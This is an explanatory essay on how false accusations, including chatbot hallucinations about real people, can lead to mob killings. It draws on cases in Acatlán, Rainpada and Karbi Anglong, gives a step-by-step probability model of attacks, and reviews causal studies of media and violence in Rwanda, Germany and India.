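# Fabricated accusations by language models and the path to real-world violence

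## The steps from a false accusation to an attack

A fabricated accusation is a false statement, made up by a person or a machine, that an identifiable person or group committed a crime or serious wrong. Such accusations have led to mob killings in several countries, most clearly in India, where rumours of child kidnapping spread on WhatsApp. Language models, which are trained to predict text, now produce fabricated accusations as well. A model's output can present a real person's invented crime as fact, even when nobody asked for a falsehood. This kind of error is usually called a hallucination.

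On 29 August 2018 a crowd in Acatlán, a small town in the Mexican state of Puebla, killed Ricardo Flores, a 21-year-old law student, and his uncle Alberto, a farmer. BBC News' *Burned to death because of a rumour on WhatsApp* begins its account with a message, passed from phone to phone, that named nobody but warned of "a plague of child kidnappers" who took children's organs. Residents noticed the two men near a primary school and accosted them, and police took the pair to the station for disturbing the peace. Officers repeatedly told the people outside that the men were minor offenders. One man livestreamed an appeal for support, another rang the town hall's bells, and a third used a loudspeaker to collect money for petrol. The crowd then forced the gate, beat the two men and set them on fire.

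Nobody was hurt in the other case. A journalist asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included an invented charge of embezzlement against Mark Walters, an American radio host. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist knew within 90 minutes that the charge was false. Walters later sued OpenAI and lost. Unlike the Acatlán message, which named no one and spread through a whole town, the charge named one man and was shown to a single reader, who doubted it.

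The path from a false accusation to an attack has six steps. Someone or something invents the accusation (invention), it reaches people (reach), they believe it (belief), and it points to a person or place that people can get to (target). People then gather and attack (gathering), and nobody stops them (non-intervention).

The sequence can start with either of two kinds of false accusation, a rumour or a misidentification. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) uses the political scientist Adam Berinsky's definition of a rumour as a statement that lacks "specific standards of evidence". Some rumours turn out to be true. Misidentification means naming or picturing an innocent person as the one who committed a real crime. The accusation in Acatlán was a rumour; Ricardo's mother said that no child had disappeared and that nobody had filed a complaint.

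### What counts as evidence for each step

The best evidence that an accusation was invented is the earliest surviving copy of the claim, together with police or court records showing that the crime did not happen or that someone else committed it. Users can save a chatbot's answer and the prompt that produced it, but WhatsApp rumours leave much less evidence because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and receiver read a message and the company cannot trace where a text began. BBC News could establish only that the Acatlán rumour started "somewhere unknown".

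Total shares or views are weak evidence that a claim reached the attackers before a particular attack. Investigators can check whether it did through phones, group chat membership or interviews.

Belief is harder to observe, since anyone on trial for a mob killing has a motive to claim they believed the rumour, but experiments help. Badrinathan and colleagues played short newscasts through headphones to 1,800 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, and 1,500 in Punjab, Pakistan. Each newscast described a mob attack that followed a rumour, and in some, chosen at random, the newsreader added that journalists had investigated the rumour and found it baseless. The correction lowered belief in the rumour and also lowered support for the attackers, by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan, though not where the rumour concerned beef smuggling in India. So belief in a rumour seems to increase approval of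 mob violence. The experiments don't show whether it also leads people to take part, because the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to ask about participation, and listeners heard each correction after the attack in the story was over.

People may believe warnings of danger more readily than other information. In *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren report five studies in which participants judged which of two sources knew more. The results suggest that people judge a source more competent when it mentions a threat.

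Evidence of a target is any detail that let people single out someone nearby, such as a name with an address, a photograph, a number plate or a sighting outside a school. Vagueness can make a rumour more dangerous, because almost any unfamiliar man fits a warning about kidnappers in the district. An accusation against a named radio host endangers one person, who may live a thousand miles from whoever reads it.

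Useful records of how a crowd gathered include videos, the wording of calls to assemble and the times when people arrived. A large crowd is poor evidence that most people in a town were ready for violence. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His model gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts alone, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the crowd would stop at one member, even though the average threshold would barely change.

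Social ties can help turn an accusation into an attack. *The "Dark Side" of Community Ties* (Nussio, 2024) argues that Mexican lynch mobs, which usually have no standing organisation behind them, rely on local solidarity and peer pressure. *The politics of contemporary lynching in Mexico* (Edinburgh University Press, 2026) describes lynching as a collective judgement that communities reach by interpreting events, including rumours, and objects to treating it as a mere outburst of emotion. On either account, evidence about how a crowd gathers has to cover the town as well as the message.

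Studying why nobody intervenes requires evidence of attacks that somebody prevented, which researchers long ignored. *The Course of Law* (Makovi, Hagen and Bearman, 2016) used newspapers to find 1,277 occasions between 1882 and 1930 on which mainly white mobs set out to kill Black people in Georgia, Mississippi and North Carolina. Someone, usually a local sheriff or deputy, intervened in 55% of them, ranging from 35% in Mississippi to 80% in North Carolina. The article is less clear on how often this worked. Its text says that interventions thwarted about one attempt in three, while a table lists 46% as successful. Moving or hiding the prisoner was associated with success, and confronting the mob with failure. *Averted Lynching*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Hagen, Makovi and Bearman, 2013), traced the standard view that economic competition drove lynching to counting only the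 mobs that killed.

Police intervention also affects the outcome in Mexico. The day after the Acatlán killings, officers in San Martín Tilcajete, Oaxaca, rescued seven housepainters whom residents had accused of kidnapping children. TecScience's *Between Justice and Fear* describes a database, compiled from newspapers, of 2,032 lynching incidents in Mexico from 2009 to 2022. The authorities intervened in a little over half of them, though sometimes they only arrested the victim. At least a quarter of the incidents ended in the victim's death.

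*Introducing the Lynching in Latin America (LYLA) dataset* (Nussio and Clayton, 2025) records 2,818 reported lynching events in 18 countries between 2010 and 2019. Even data this good cannot show how dangerous an accusation is, because they leave out the accusations that came to nothing.

### The chance of an attack as a product

Makovi and colleagues wrote the number of lynchings in a county and year as an equation:

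lynchings = mobs × [P(no intervention | mob) + P(intervention | mob) × P(intervention fails | intervention)]

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". The same reasoning extends backwards to the accusation itself. Let R mean that an accusation reaches a community, B that enough people there believe it, T that it points to someone within their reach, G that they gather to attack, and U that nobody stops them. Then, for any one accusation:

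P(attack) = P(R) × P(B | R) × P(T | R, B) × P(G | R, B, T) × P(U | R, B, T, G)

Invention enters as a count. If people and machines invent N accusations, the expected number of attacks is N × P(attack).

The values in this example are purely illustrative and come from no data.

| Step | Illustrative chance, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Reach | 1 in 10 |
| Belief | 1 in 5 |
| Target | 1 in 20 |
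| Gathering | 1 in 100 |
| Non-intervention | 1 in 2 |

Multiplying these chances gives one attack for every 200,000 accusations, so a million accusations would lead to five attacks on average. Halving any one of the chances, or the number of accusations, would lower the average to 2.5, so a remedy can be worth having even if it doesn't act on the most alarming step. But the chance of at least one attack would fall much less, from 99.3% to 91.8% if the accusations are independent of one another.

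Experience with a small number of accusations can be misleading. Someone who followed 1,000 of these accusations would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no attack, and might wrongly conclude that they were harmless. A million forwarded copies of one rumour should be counted in the formula as greater reach for a single accusation, not as a million separate trials, because the copies largely succeed or fail together.

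### Where the formula misleads

The product is exact only if each factor is conditional on the steps before it. In practice, researchers measure belief in one place and crowds in another, then multiply the averages. This gives the wrong result when a common cause, such as fear, drives both. Frightened people are quicker to believe a rumour and quicker to gather.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that half of all communities are fearful and half are calm. In the fearful communities, the chance of belief is 30% and the chance of gathering is 1.8%. In the calm ones, the chances are 10% and 0.2%. The averages are still 20% and 1%, as in the table, but a million accusations now produce seven attacks instead of five. About 96% of those attacks happen in fearful communities, so a remedy that worked only in calm ones would prevent almost none of them.

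People may join an attack without first believing the accusation. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, argue that in a conflict between groups people pass on rumours mainly to coordinate. The sender signals readiness to act, the receiver tries to gauge how many others are ready, and the truth of the story hardly matters to either. They draw on Donald Horowitz's study of ethnic riots, in which he writes that rumour prevails "because it orders and organizes action-in-process". If that is right, halving the number of people who believe an accusation would cut attacks by much less than half, because many in the crowd were already looking for an occasion to attack.

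The chapter is theoretical and does not set out to offer firm evidence. It concerns rival groups and fits the Acatlán case less well, since the men who died there came from the area. The experiment in India and Pakistan gives some evidence against it. Hostility between groups was high there, yet the correction worked about as well on people who distrusted the minority as on others. The chapter and the experiment could both be right if the truth matters more to the neighbours who approve or disapprove of an attack than to the people who carry it out.

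Later steps can also set off earlier ones again. In Acatlán, news of the arrest spread just as the rumour had, and the livestream and the bells brought the accusation to more people while the crowd was already forming. Applying the formula only once leaves out this repetition and so understates how fast the danger grows once there is a target.

### Where AI and the remedies act

Artificial intelligence (AI) can play three roles in the sequence. First, it can invent an accusation, as ChatGPT did with Walters, which adds to the number in circulation. Second, it can repeat a rumour that people started, either in a chatbot's answer or in an AI Overview, the summary written by a language model that Google shows above its search results. Repetition spreads the rumour somewhat further, but the greater worry is that people may believe a claim more readily when it appears in the even tone of a reference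 work. Third, AI can produce images that support an accusation, though these come from image and video generators, which are different systems from the language models that write text. A convincing picture can affect two steps at once, because it looks like proof and can link a vague story to a specific person or place.

People invented the Acatlán rumour without a machine, and rumours like it were never scarce. The number of false accusations that chatbots add may therefore matter less than whether an accusation seems authoritative or comes with a fake photograph, at least while most chatbot answers go to one reader at a time.

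The main remedies act on different steps. Friction, a design change that makes sharing slower or more laborious without removing content, lowers reach. WhatsApp added friction in 2018 when it limited forwarding a message to many groups. Provenance, a record or hidden mark that shows where content came from and whether AI made or changed it, affects belief if people see the mark and trust it. Legal remedies act mostly through deterrence. Suits for defamation, the legal wrong of communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation, give speakers and AI companies a reason to prevent false accusations from being invented and repeated. Criminal charges, such as those against nine people over the Acatlán killings, can discourage people from gathering.

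## Child-kidnapping rumours and mob killings in India

Mobs in India had been killing people over much the same rumour for more than a year before the deaths in Acatlán. The wave began in the eastern state of Jharkhand, where crowds killed seven men in two incidents near Jamshedpur on 18 May 2017, according to The Caravan's *A Jharkhand government probe into 2017 lynchings*. The killings resumed in spring 2018 in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and by mid-July crowds had also killed people in Assam, Maharashtra and Karnataka. Indians usually call the supposed crime "child-lifting". Most of the victims were outsiders where they died, and almost none of these places had recorded a child abduction in the previous three months.

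### A child-safety film from Karachi

One video turned up in several of these states. The marketing firm Spectrum Y&R made it in 2016 for Roshni Helpline, a Pakistani charity that looks for missing children. Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* describes it in full. The video imitates security camera footage, with a running clock and the label "CAM 1", and shows boys playing cricket in a street. Two people in dark helmets ride up on a motorbike, and the passenger picks up a small boy. They speed away with the other children running after them, then return. The passenger puts the boy down and unrolls a banner about how little time it takes to kidnap a child in Karachi. The credits include a request that viewers keep an eye on their children.

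Somebody cut the film of the staged kidnapping before the motorbike returned, which made the kidnapping look real. People who passed on such material added a place and a date. *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, found that messages about kidnappers kept similar themes from state to state while the language, text or voiceover changed. In Tamil Nadu, one claim was that kidnappers had taken 52 children from a single district. Other messages imitated local police bulletins. The realistic film and the text placing the crime nearby affected both whether people believed the rumour and whom they targeted.

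Karen Rebelo, an editor at the small Mumbai fact-checking newsroom BOOM, began looking into the clip after reports linked it to the seven deaths in Jharkhand. The girls' headscarves did not look Indian to her. She spent much of a day searching YouTube for terms such as "child kidnapping" and "CCTV" until she found a longer copy that included the ending. BOOM published her findings on 23 May 2017, five days after the killings.

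The film kept spreading after the correction. A year later the cut version went viral in Tamil Nadu, where a mob killed an elderly woman, and reports then linked it to two more deaths in Assam. These links are based largely on the film circulating at the time, so they don't show which of the attackers had watched it. BOOM's article stayed on a website while people passed copies of the film from phone to phone, and someone who received a copy had no particular reason to look for the article.

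Rebelo told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that few viral clips involve sophisticated forgery. Most are real footage that someone has cut or presented as coming from another place and time. Another video from 2018 showed rows of dead children under sheets while a voice warned parents about child snatchers. The children had died in a chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, in August 2013. A third video, 34 seconds long, ended with an instruction to share it in all of one's WhatsApp groups and an insult for anyone who refused.

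### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

Rainpada is a hamlet of about 1,000 people in the Dhule district of Maharashtra. Many people there cannot read, but videos still reached them. In BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp*, a student from a nearby village said that young people who had moved to towns forwarded messages to their village's group, and the messages then spread by word of mouth. Sakharam Pawar, a member of the village council, had only a basic Nokia phone and heard the kidnapping rumours from neighbours. In Mullangi, six miles away, frightened parents stopped going to work in the fields.

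At about nine on a Sunday morning, five men got off a bus near Rainpada to visit the weekly market. They belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community whose members live mostly on alms, and had come about 300 miles from Solapur district. They had told the local police they were in the area to beg, according to Sadaf Modak, who covered the trial for The Indian Express.

One of the men offered a biscuit to a young girl. According to the police and the defence lawyers, a 22-year-old student saw this, raised the alarm and began to question the men, and others joined in. Gangurde, a mason and eyewitness, told Scroll.in that the five men tried to hide in a stream, but people dragged them out and chased them into Rainpada. When Pawar went to see what the noise was, about 40 people were beating the men with slippers, stones and fists while a few hundred others cheered and dozens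 filmed.

Gangurde tried to stop the attackers, who hit him too. Pawar and a few others got the five men into the village council office, where they locked the door and barred the windows. The crowd outside grew for about 40 minutes. The Pulitzer Center's reporter estimates that it numbered in the thousands, which would be more than the hamlet's population, though it was market day. Then the crowd broke in and killed all five men.

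The police set out from Pimpalner, the nearest town, just after eleven and took almost an hour to arrive. Sources disagree about when the attack began, which affects how one judges the police. The Wire's *In Another Rumour-Triggered Lynching, Five Men Killed in Maharashtra* carries an early police statement that the men reached the village at eleven, in which case officers left almost at once. If the men arrived at nine, as later reports say, nearly two hours passed before help set out, and the victims were probably dead or dying by then. The police also said at first that the mob had dragged the men into the office, but in Pawar's account the office was a hiding place. Makovi and colleagues associated hiding the victim with success in the American South. At Rainpada, hiding the men gained about 40 minutes, but the police were too far away to arrive in that time.

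Police used bystanders' footage to identify suspects and arrested 28 people. Reports conflict on what the suspects said about their role and motives. BuzzFeed News reported that each had admitted taking part and blamed the rumour videos, and defence lawyers said their clients had honestly believed the five were kidnappers. The senior jailer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that all of them denied any part in the violence. A sessions court later found seven men guilty of murder, kidnapping and assault and sentenced them to life imprisonment. The judge, F. A. M. Khwaja, wrote that the case showed how false claims can spread "like a tornado" on social media.

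### Karbi Anglong, 8 June 2018

Three weeks earlier, a crowd in the Karbi Anglong district of Assam, in the north-east, had killed Nilotpal Das, a 29-year-old musician, and Abhijit Nath, a 30-year-old engineer and businessman. The two friends came from Guwahati, the state's largest city, and had driven to a waterfall to look for unusual fish for Nath's collection. According to Scroll.in, phone-mast records show that they left the highway for the waterfall at about 6.30pm, and the crowd killed them within the next hour and a half.

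Warnings about child snatchers were already circulating on social media when, according to the police, a local man invented a specific accusation against Das and Nath. The police said that the man, Alphajoz Timung, met the two near the waterfall and called them kidnappers, and that they argued with him and drove off. Global Voices' *Mob lynching in India based on WhatsApp rumors* (2018) reports that, according to the head of the state police, Timung was still angry and told villagers the pair had taken a child. Rumours on social media allegedly put the kidnapped boy in a black SUV, according to DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India* (2018), a detail that would have made the two easy to find.

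If the police are right, someone lied because of a personal quarrel, and the general rumour made the lie believable. The attack followed the accusation so quickly that a fact-checker would have had less than two hours to notice the claim, disprove it and reach the people who were stopping the car.

The crowd stopped the car at the village of Panjuri Kachari and pulled the men out. Scroll.in put the number of attackers at about 100, and other reports put it at around 250. In a video of the attack, Das begs for his life and says he is Assamese. That may not have helped him, since the district's Karbi people are ethnically distinct from the Assamese. After the killing, young Assamese men in the neighbouring district of Nagaon allegedly tried to attack people from Karbi Anglong who had nothing to do with it.

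At about 9.15 that evening, police phoned the two fathers to say there had been a major accident. Newslaundry reported that the authorities ordered an inquiry into possible police failures. But an official seems to have tried to stop the crowd, because the eventual convictions include obstructing a public servant.

The trial took almost eight years. Police arrested 48 people, including three juveniles whose cases went to a separate court. In April 2026, after hearing 71 witnesses, a court in Nagaon convicted 20 of the other 45, including Timung, and acquitted 25, according to The Sentinel's *Abhi-Neel Lynching Case*. The court found all 20 guilty of murder as members of an unlawful assembly and sentenced them to life in prison. The verdict does not depend on who made up the story of the missing boy.

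NDTV's *20 Get Life Term In Assam For Lynching 2 Over Child-Lifting Rumour* notes that several witnesses had turned hostile, meaning they withdrew or changed their evidence in court. EastMojo's *Centre returns anti-lynching bills of Rajasthan, Manipur for clarification* (2026) lists witness intimidation and delay among the other difficulties. The victims' fathers said many of the accused had escaped conviction for lack of direct evidence. The Wire's *20 Convicted by Gauhati Court in 2018 Assam Mob Lynching Case* (2026) reports that the families plan to challenge the acquittals in the state's high court.

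### Counting the killings

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The most cited figure comes from IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, which counted 33 people killed in 69 incidents of mob violence over child-kidnapping rumours between January 2017 and July 2018. At least 36 of those incidents therefore killed no one.

BuzzFeed News produced a smaller count, limited to lynchings in which public officials said that misinformation on WhatsApp had incited the mob. It found at least 16, with 29 deaths, between May 2018 and its report a few months later. This figure overlaps with IndiaSpend's, so the two cannot be added together. IndiaSpend includes any attack that involved a kidnapping rumour, even if nobody died. The BuzzFeed News count depends on what officials believed about the source of the rumour, and they had some reason to blame an American company because the alternative was often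 to blame the police.

The Indian government keeps no tally of lynchings, and the national crime statistics have no category for them. In 2018 the penal code had no separate offence of lynching, so prosecutors charged the killers of Das and Nath with murder, rioting and unlawful assembly. Counts of those charges do not distinguish mob killings from other murders. Several states have passed anti-lynching bills, but in 2026 the national government returned the Rajasthan and Manipur bills for clarification.

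Researchers therefore have to rely on news reports, which miss attacks in remote places and in areas whose languages national editors do not follow. The resulting totals are hard to reconcile. Banaji and Bhat report more than forty murders linked to kidnapping rumours since 2017. The Caravan reports 44 lynching deaths nationwide between May 2015 and December 2018, a period in which mobs also killed many people over cattle and beef.

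The trend is uncertain for the same reason. According to the headline of IndiaSpend's analysis, reproduced in Nordot's *A Fake News Led To Mob Lynching*, there was only one such attack before 2017, in 2012. Better reporting alone cannot explain a rise from one to 69. But journalists find more kidnapping rumours when they look for them, and few were looking in earlier years. Mob killing itself was not new. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, when hardly any villagers had WhatsApp.

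### Prejudice, strangers and the phone

Many people in India concluded that the technology was the main cause. Two days after the Rainpada killings, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told WhatsApp that it could not "evade accountability and responsibility". A senior official at the ministry compared the company to a gun manufacturer that denies any blame for a killing. Pawar, who had tried to save the five men, also blamed WhatsApp. He said that he had lived in Rainpada since childhood and that the village had no history of violence.

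M. Ramkumar, then the district's police superintendent, said that 26 of the 28 people arrested were between 20 and 25 years old and used WhatsApp. This is limited evidence that the app led them to join the mob, because it was so common among young men in the district that almost any group of them would have looked similar. Ramkumar gave no figure for young men from the same villages who used WhatsApp and did not join the mob, which would have been a more useful comparison. Fear of kidnappers had also spread through many villages around Rainpada, including among people without smartphones, and the great majority of those who heard the rumour did not attack anyone.

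*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), is the most detailed attempt at a different explanation. WhatsApp funded it through one of 20 research awards made in 2018. Banaji and Bhat say they had full control of their data and a guarantee that neither WhatsApp nor its owner, Facebook, would interfere with their conclusions. Their team spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, in 65 long interviews and 16 focus groups, and interviewed ten experts. It also collected more than 1,000 pieces of content that users had received or forwarded.

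Banaji and colleagues found that the people most likely to create and share hateful messages about minorities were men from the upper and middle castes who handled the technology well. These men shared such messages because the content agreed with what they already thought of Muslims and of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order. This was nearly the opposite of a common assumption at the time, that poor, rural and barely literate people spread false messages because they could not recognise them. One police official spoke of "a smartphone and an idiot holding it". The researchers concluded that most of the misinformation behind mob violence spreads through prejudice and ideology, and that teaching people to spot a doctored picture would do little to stop it.

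That conclusion covers all kinds of mob violence, including attacks over cattle and beef, but child-kidnapping rumours were an exception. In these cases the researchers found no ideological motive and no clear pattern in the caste or religion of attackers and victims. People passed the warnings on because they mistrusted strangers and trusted the friend or group that had sent the message. Some felt a civic duty to warn others, and some liked to be the first in the neighbourhood with news. A few who doubted a message kept quiet out of respect for the sender.

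Interviews can show how people explain their own behaviour but not how common each motive is, so the statement that prejudice accounts for most cases goes further than the method allows. Local organisations and contacts helped find the participants, who chose which messages to show. Because of encryption, the researchers couldn't check whether these messages were typical. They also couldn't determine what would have happened without WhatsApp, because they had no comparable group of people who lived through the same rumours without it. The sample did not include Assam, Jharkhand or Tamil Nadu, where many of the killings took place.

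WhatsApp explains how a film from Karachi or a photograph from Syria could reach a hamlet where many people cannot read, but mistrust of strangers explains why a crowd took a biscuit as proof of kidnapping. Kalidas Shinde, a researcher at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences who belongs to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi community, says that other Indians have long shunned it. People who forward a warning about strangers may have no particular group in mind, but a crowd deciding which stranger is dangerous can fall back on old prejudices. Banaji and colleagues say that commentators have overestimated the technology's role, though they also say that WhatsApp could still do much to prevent killings.

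### Police warnings and arrests

The Dhule police had been discussing how to warn people about the rumours since May 2018, but they ran most of their campaign after the killings in Rainpada. Two hours after the five men died, officers went to a local cable news station and had its editor write a warning, which ran along the bottom of the screen for 48 hours. The authorities also cut off the internet for a day, handed out pamphlets and put up banners, including one in Rainpada a week after the killings.

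The police also used WhatsApp themselves. They set up a hierarchy of groups in which each police station was responsible for 100 villages, and officers monitored some of the village groups. Messages posted at the top could reach villages across the district by the same route as the rumours. This was probably the most promising part of the campaign, because frightened people did not have to look for a correction.

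A local charity added street theatre. Nine students performed a 16-minute play in the regional dialect about a bedsheet seller who is nearly killed after offering a child some chocolate. Before setting out, they asked the police for protection in case villagers mistook them for kidnappers. A few days before the Rainpada killings, a mob in the north-eastern state of Tripura had killed Sukanta Chakraborty, whom the state government had hired to travel between villages with a loudspeaker, telling people that the rumours were false. He too was a stranger to the villagers, and his official role did not protect him. People whom residents already know can deliver such warnings with less risk.

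It is unknown whether any of this prevented an attack. The experiment by Badrinathan and colleagues gives some reason to think corrections help, but nobody compared villages that received the Dhule campaign with villages that did not. Killings are so rare in any one district that a year without one would be likely even if the campaign had no effect.

Police intervention had the clearest effect when officers reached a crowd in time. In Malegaon, a city in Maharashtra, police rescued a family of five from a mob on the same day as the Rainpada killings, although the crowd attacked the officers and overturned one of their vehicles. In one of the Jharkhand attacks of May 2017, an inspector and two constables were too few to stop the mob, but their arrival distracted it long enough for three of its four captives to run, The Caravan reported. The mob killed the man who was left behind, then chased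 one of the others up a hill and killed him too.

Police quickly made many arrests, partly because the attackers were willing to kill on camera. Punishment was much slower and less certain. A court in Jamshedpur has given five men life sentences for the other Jharkhand attack of that day, at Nagadih, according to The Avenue Mail's *Jamshedpur Court Sentences Five to Life Imprisonment in 2017 Nagadih Lynching Case*. Together with the 20 convictions in Assam and the seven in Dhule, these sentences show that being part of a large crowd does not guarantee escape from punishment. But a sentence passed eight years later does little to deter someone who believes a kidnapper is driving away with a child.

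Mass arrests caused further harm. A resident of Panjuri Kachari told The Quint that the police were arresting innocent people along with the guilty and that many men had fled. Most of the men of Rainpada also left, and three weeks after the killings one elderly farmer there was paying labourers from other villages to work his field.

The rumours continued after the campaigns. In late November 2018 BOOM found child-kidnapping messages going viral again, with the same photograph of dead Syrian children that had circulated around Rainpada. In April 2020, during India's coronavirus lockdown, the messages were about supposed thieves, and a crowd in the Palghar district of Maharashtra killed two Hindu holy men and their driver. The crowd also injured several police officers who tried to intervene.

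## Studies that measure whether media cause violence

A rumour on an attacker's phone may not have caused the attack. Places where people already hate or fear a group tend to have more hostile messages and more violence, and would even if the messages had no effect. Violence can also prompt the messages that appear alongside it. And records of attacks leave out places where the same rumour spread without violence.

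The cleanest test would be to send hostile messages to randomly chosen communities and compare them with the rest, but this would be unethical. Economists have instead looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to local hatred, such as a hill or a broken cable, determines which places receive the messages. If the places are otherwise alike, the difference in violence between those that received the messages and those that didn't is an estimate of the messages' effect.

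### Radio reception in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a popular Rwandan station founded by Hutu hardliners in 1993. During the genocide of 1994, in which between 500,000 and a million people died, the station called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda is so hilly that neighbouring villages could have very different reception. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used these differences to estimate how many people the broadcasts led to take part in the genocide.

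He used software to predict the signal from the station's two transmitters for squares of 90 by 90 metres, and worked out what share of each of 1,065 villages had reception. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in local courts after the genocide. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and about 432,000 for individual violence. His main equation was, in simplified form:

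log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

A commune is a group of villages, and the commune effect removes the influence of everything villages in the same commune share. The controls include the village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how much that altitude varies. The remaining variation in reception comes mostly from whether a hill stands between the village and the transmitter, which should be unrelated to how people there felt about Tutsis. If so, β measures the effect of reception.

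Villages where reception was one standard deviation higher, or about 23 percentage points, had 12–13% more people prosecuted. Reception was not significantly related to the other village characteristics that Yanagizawa-Drott checked. He also found no effect for a second station that did not call for genocide, so a radio signal alone did not raise violence.

He attributed the participation of about 51,000 people, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. About 22,000 of them were militia members. Most of the militia effect came from reception in neighbouring villages (16,000 people) rather than in the village itself (6,000). This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the station and then recruited others face to face.

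Some of these people may have joined without believing what RTLM said about Tutsis. The station also made clear that the government would not punish killers, and threatened that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Killers could loot their victims' property as well.

Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but only about 20% of the population had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure.

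If people without a signal at home heard the broadcasts anyway, villages with and without reception would look more alike, and the study would probably underestimate RTLM's effect. But Danning suggests one way the error could be systematic. A government resettlement programme had moved many households to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the terrain may have influenced both where they went and the predicted signal.

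He also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages he had left out when fitting the model. The model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. Even if reception caused a tenth of the violence, including it might improve these predictions very little, because many other local differences matter. Still, the test shows that reception is a weak predictor of where people killed.

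Other research, which Danning summarises, gives radio a smaller role. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, but her method could not use the differences between villages within a commune, which Yanagizawa-Drott relied on. Danning accepts that the station probably had some effect. It named individuals as enemies and sometimes gave directions for finding them, and many of those it named were later murdered.

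### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Social media users choose much of what they see, which makes cause and effect harder to separate than with radio. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017. About two-thirds involved property damage, 534 were assaults, and 225 were arson attacks. They divided the country into 4,466 municipalities and followed each for 111 weeks.

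"Fanning the Flames of Hate", a study of attacks on refugees in Germany, measured local exposure by the share of residents who had been active on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. It measured hostility by the number of posts on that page each week containing the German word for refugee. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with more AfD page users. Between a week with few posts and a week with many, the rise was larger by 35% of the average attack rate in municipalities with one standard deviation more page users. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between municipalities and for national events that affected them all in the same week.

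AfD page users might still live in places that react more violently to bad news for some other reason. Müller and Schwarz therefore studied internet outages. They used internet users' reports of local faults lasting at least 24 hours to identify 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. Residents posted and commented less on the AfD page during these outages. Attacks per refugee were 70% below the average, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. The link also disappeared in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages, when the rest of the internet still worked.

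The figure of 70% rests on very few attacks. There were 3,335 incidents in almost 496,000 municipality-weeks, so the 313 municipality-weeks with Facebook outages would normally have had about two incidents in total. Müller and Schwarz report that the result also holds with a broader measure of outages, which covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, but those would normally have had only about eight incidents. They also assigned 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times over, and 97% of these trials gave a weaker result than the real outages. This makes a chance finding less likely, but it doesn't make the size of the effect much more certain.

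An early draft of *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), a study of Facebook and anti-refugee violence in Germany, drew criticism when newspapers reported on it in 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) carried a complaint that the robustness tests all confirmed the main result but none covered the outages. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* doubted that the draft could support a press report, based on an interview with the researchers, that the effect drove a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. The 2019 version does test the outage results, and a journal published the study in 2021. The two economists claim that Facebook can spread existing hostility and push some people into violence, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

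In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that a German law fining platforms for failing to remove hateful posts reduced anti-refugee crimes by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to the far right. A smaller effect is unsurprising, since removing some posts is a much milder change than cutting people off from the service.

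Müller and Schwarz have also linked Twitter use in the United States to crimes against Muslims, especially during Donald Trump's political rise. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated that analysis and confirmed that a one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with a 32% rise in hate crimes. Their replication makes calculation errors in the American study unlikely, but it did not check the German outage results.

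### Broadband and false stories in India

The Indian government's BharatNet programme is connecting about 250,000 village councils to fast internet. It connected the first 100,000 by 2017 and left the rest for a later phase. Planners chose the first areas to minimise new cable, so neighbouring villages could fall into different phases for reasons unrelated to religion. The draft paper *Rural Internet and Religious Identities* (Matzat 2024) compares places within 10 kilometres of the boundary between the first-phase areas and the rest.

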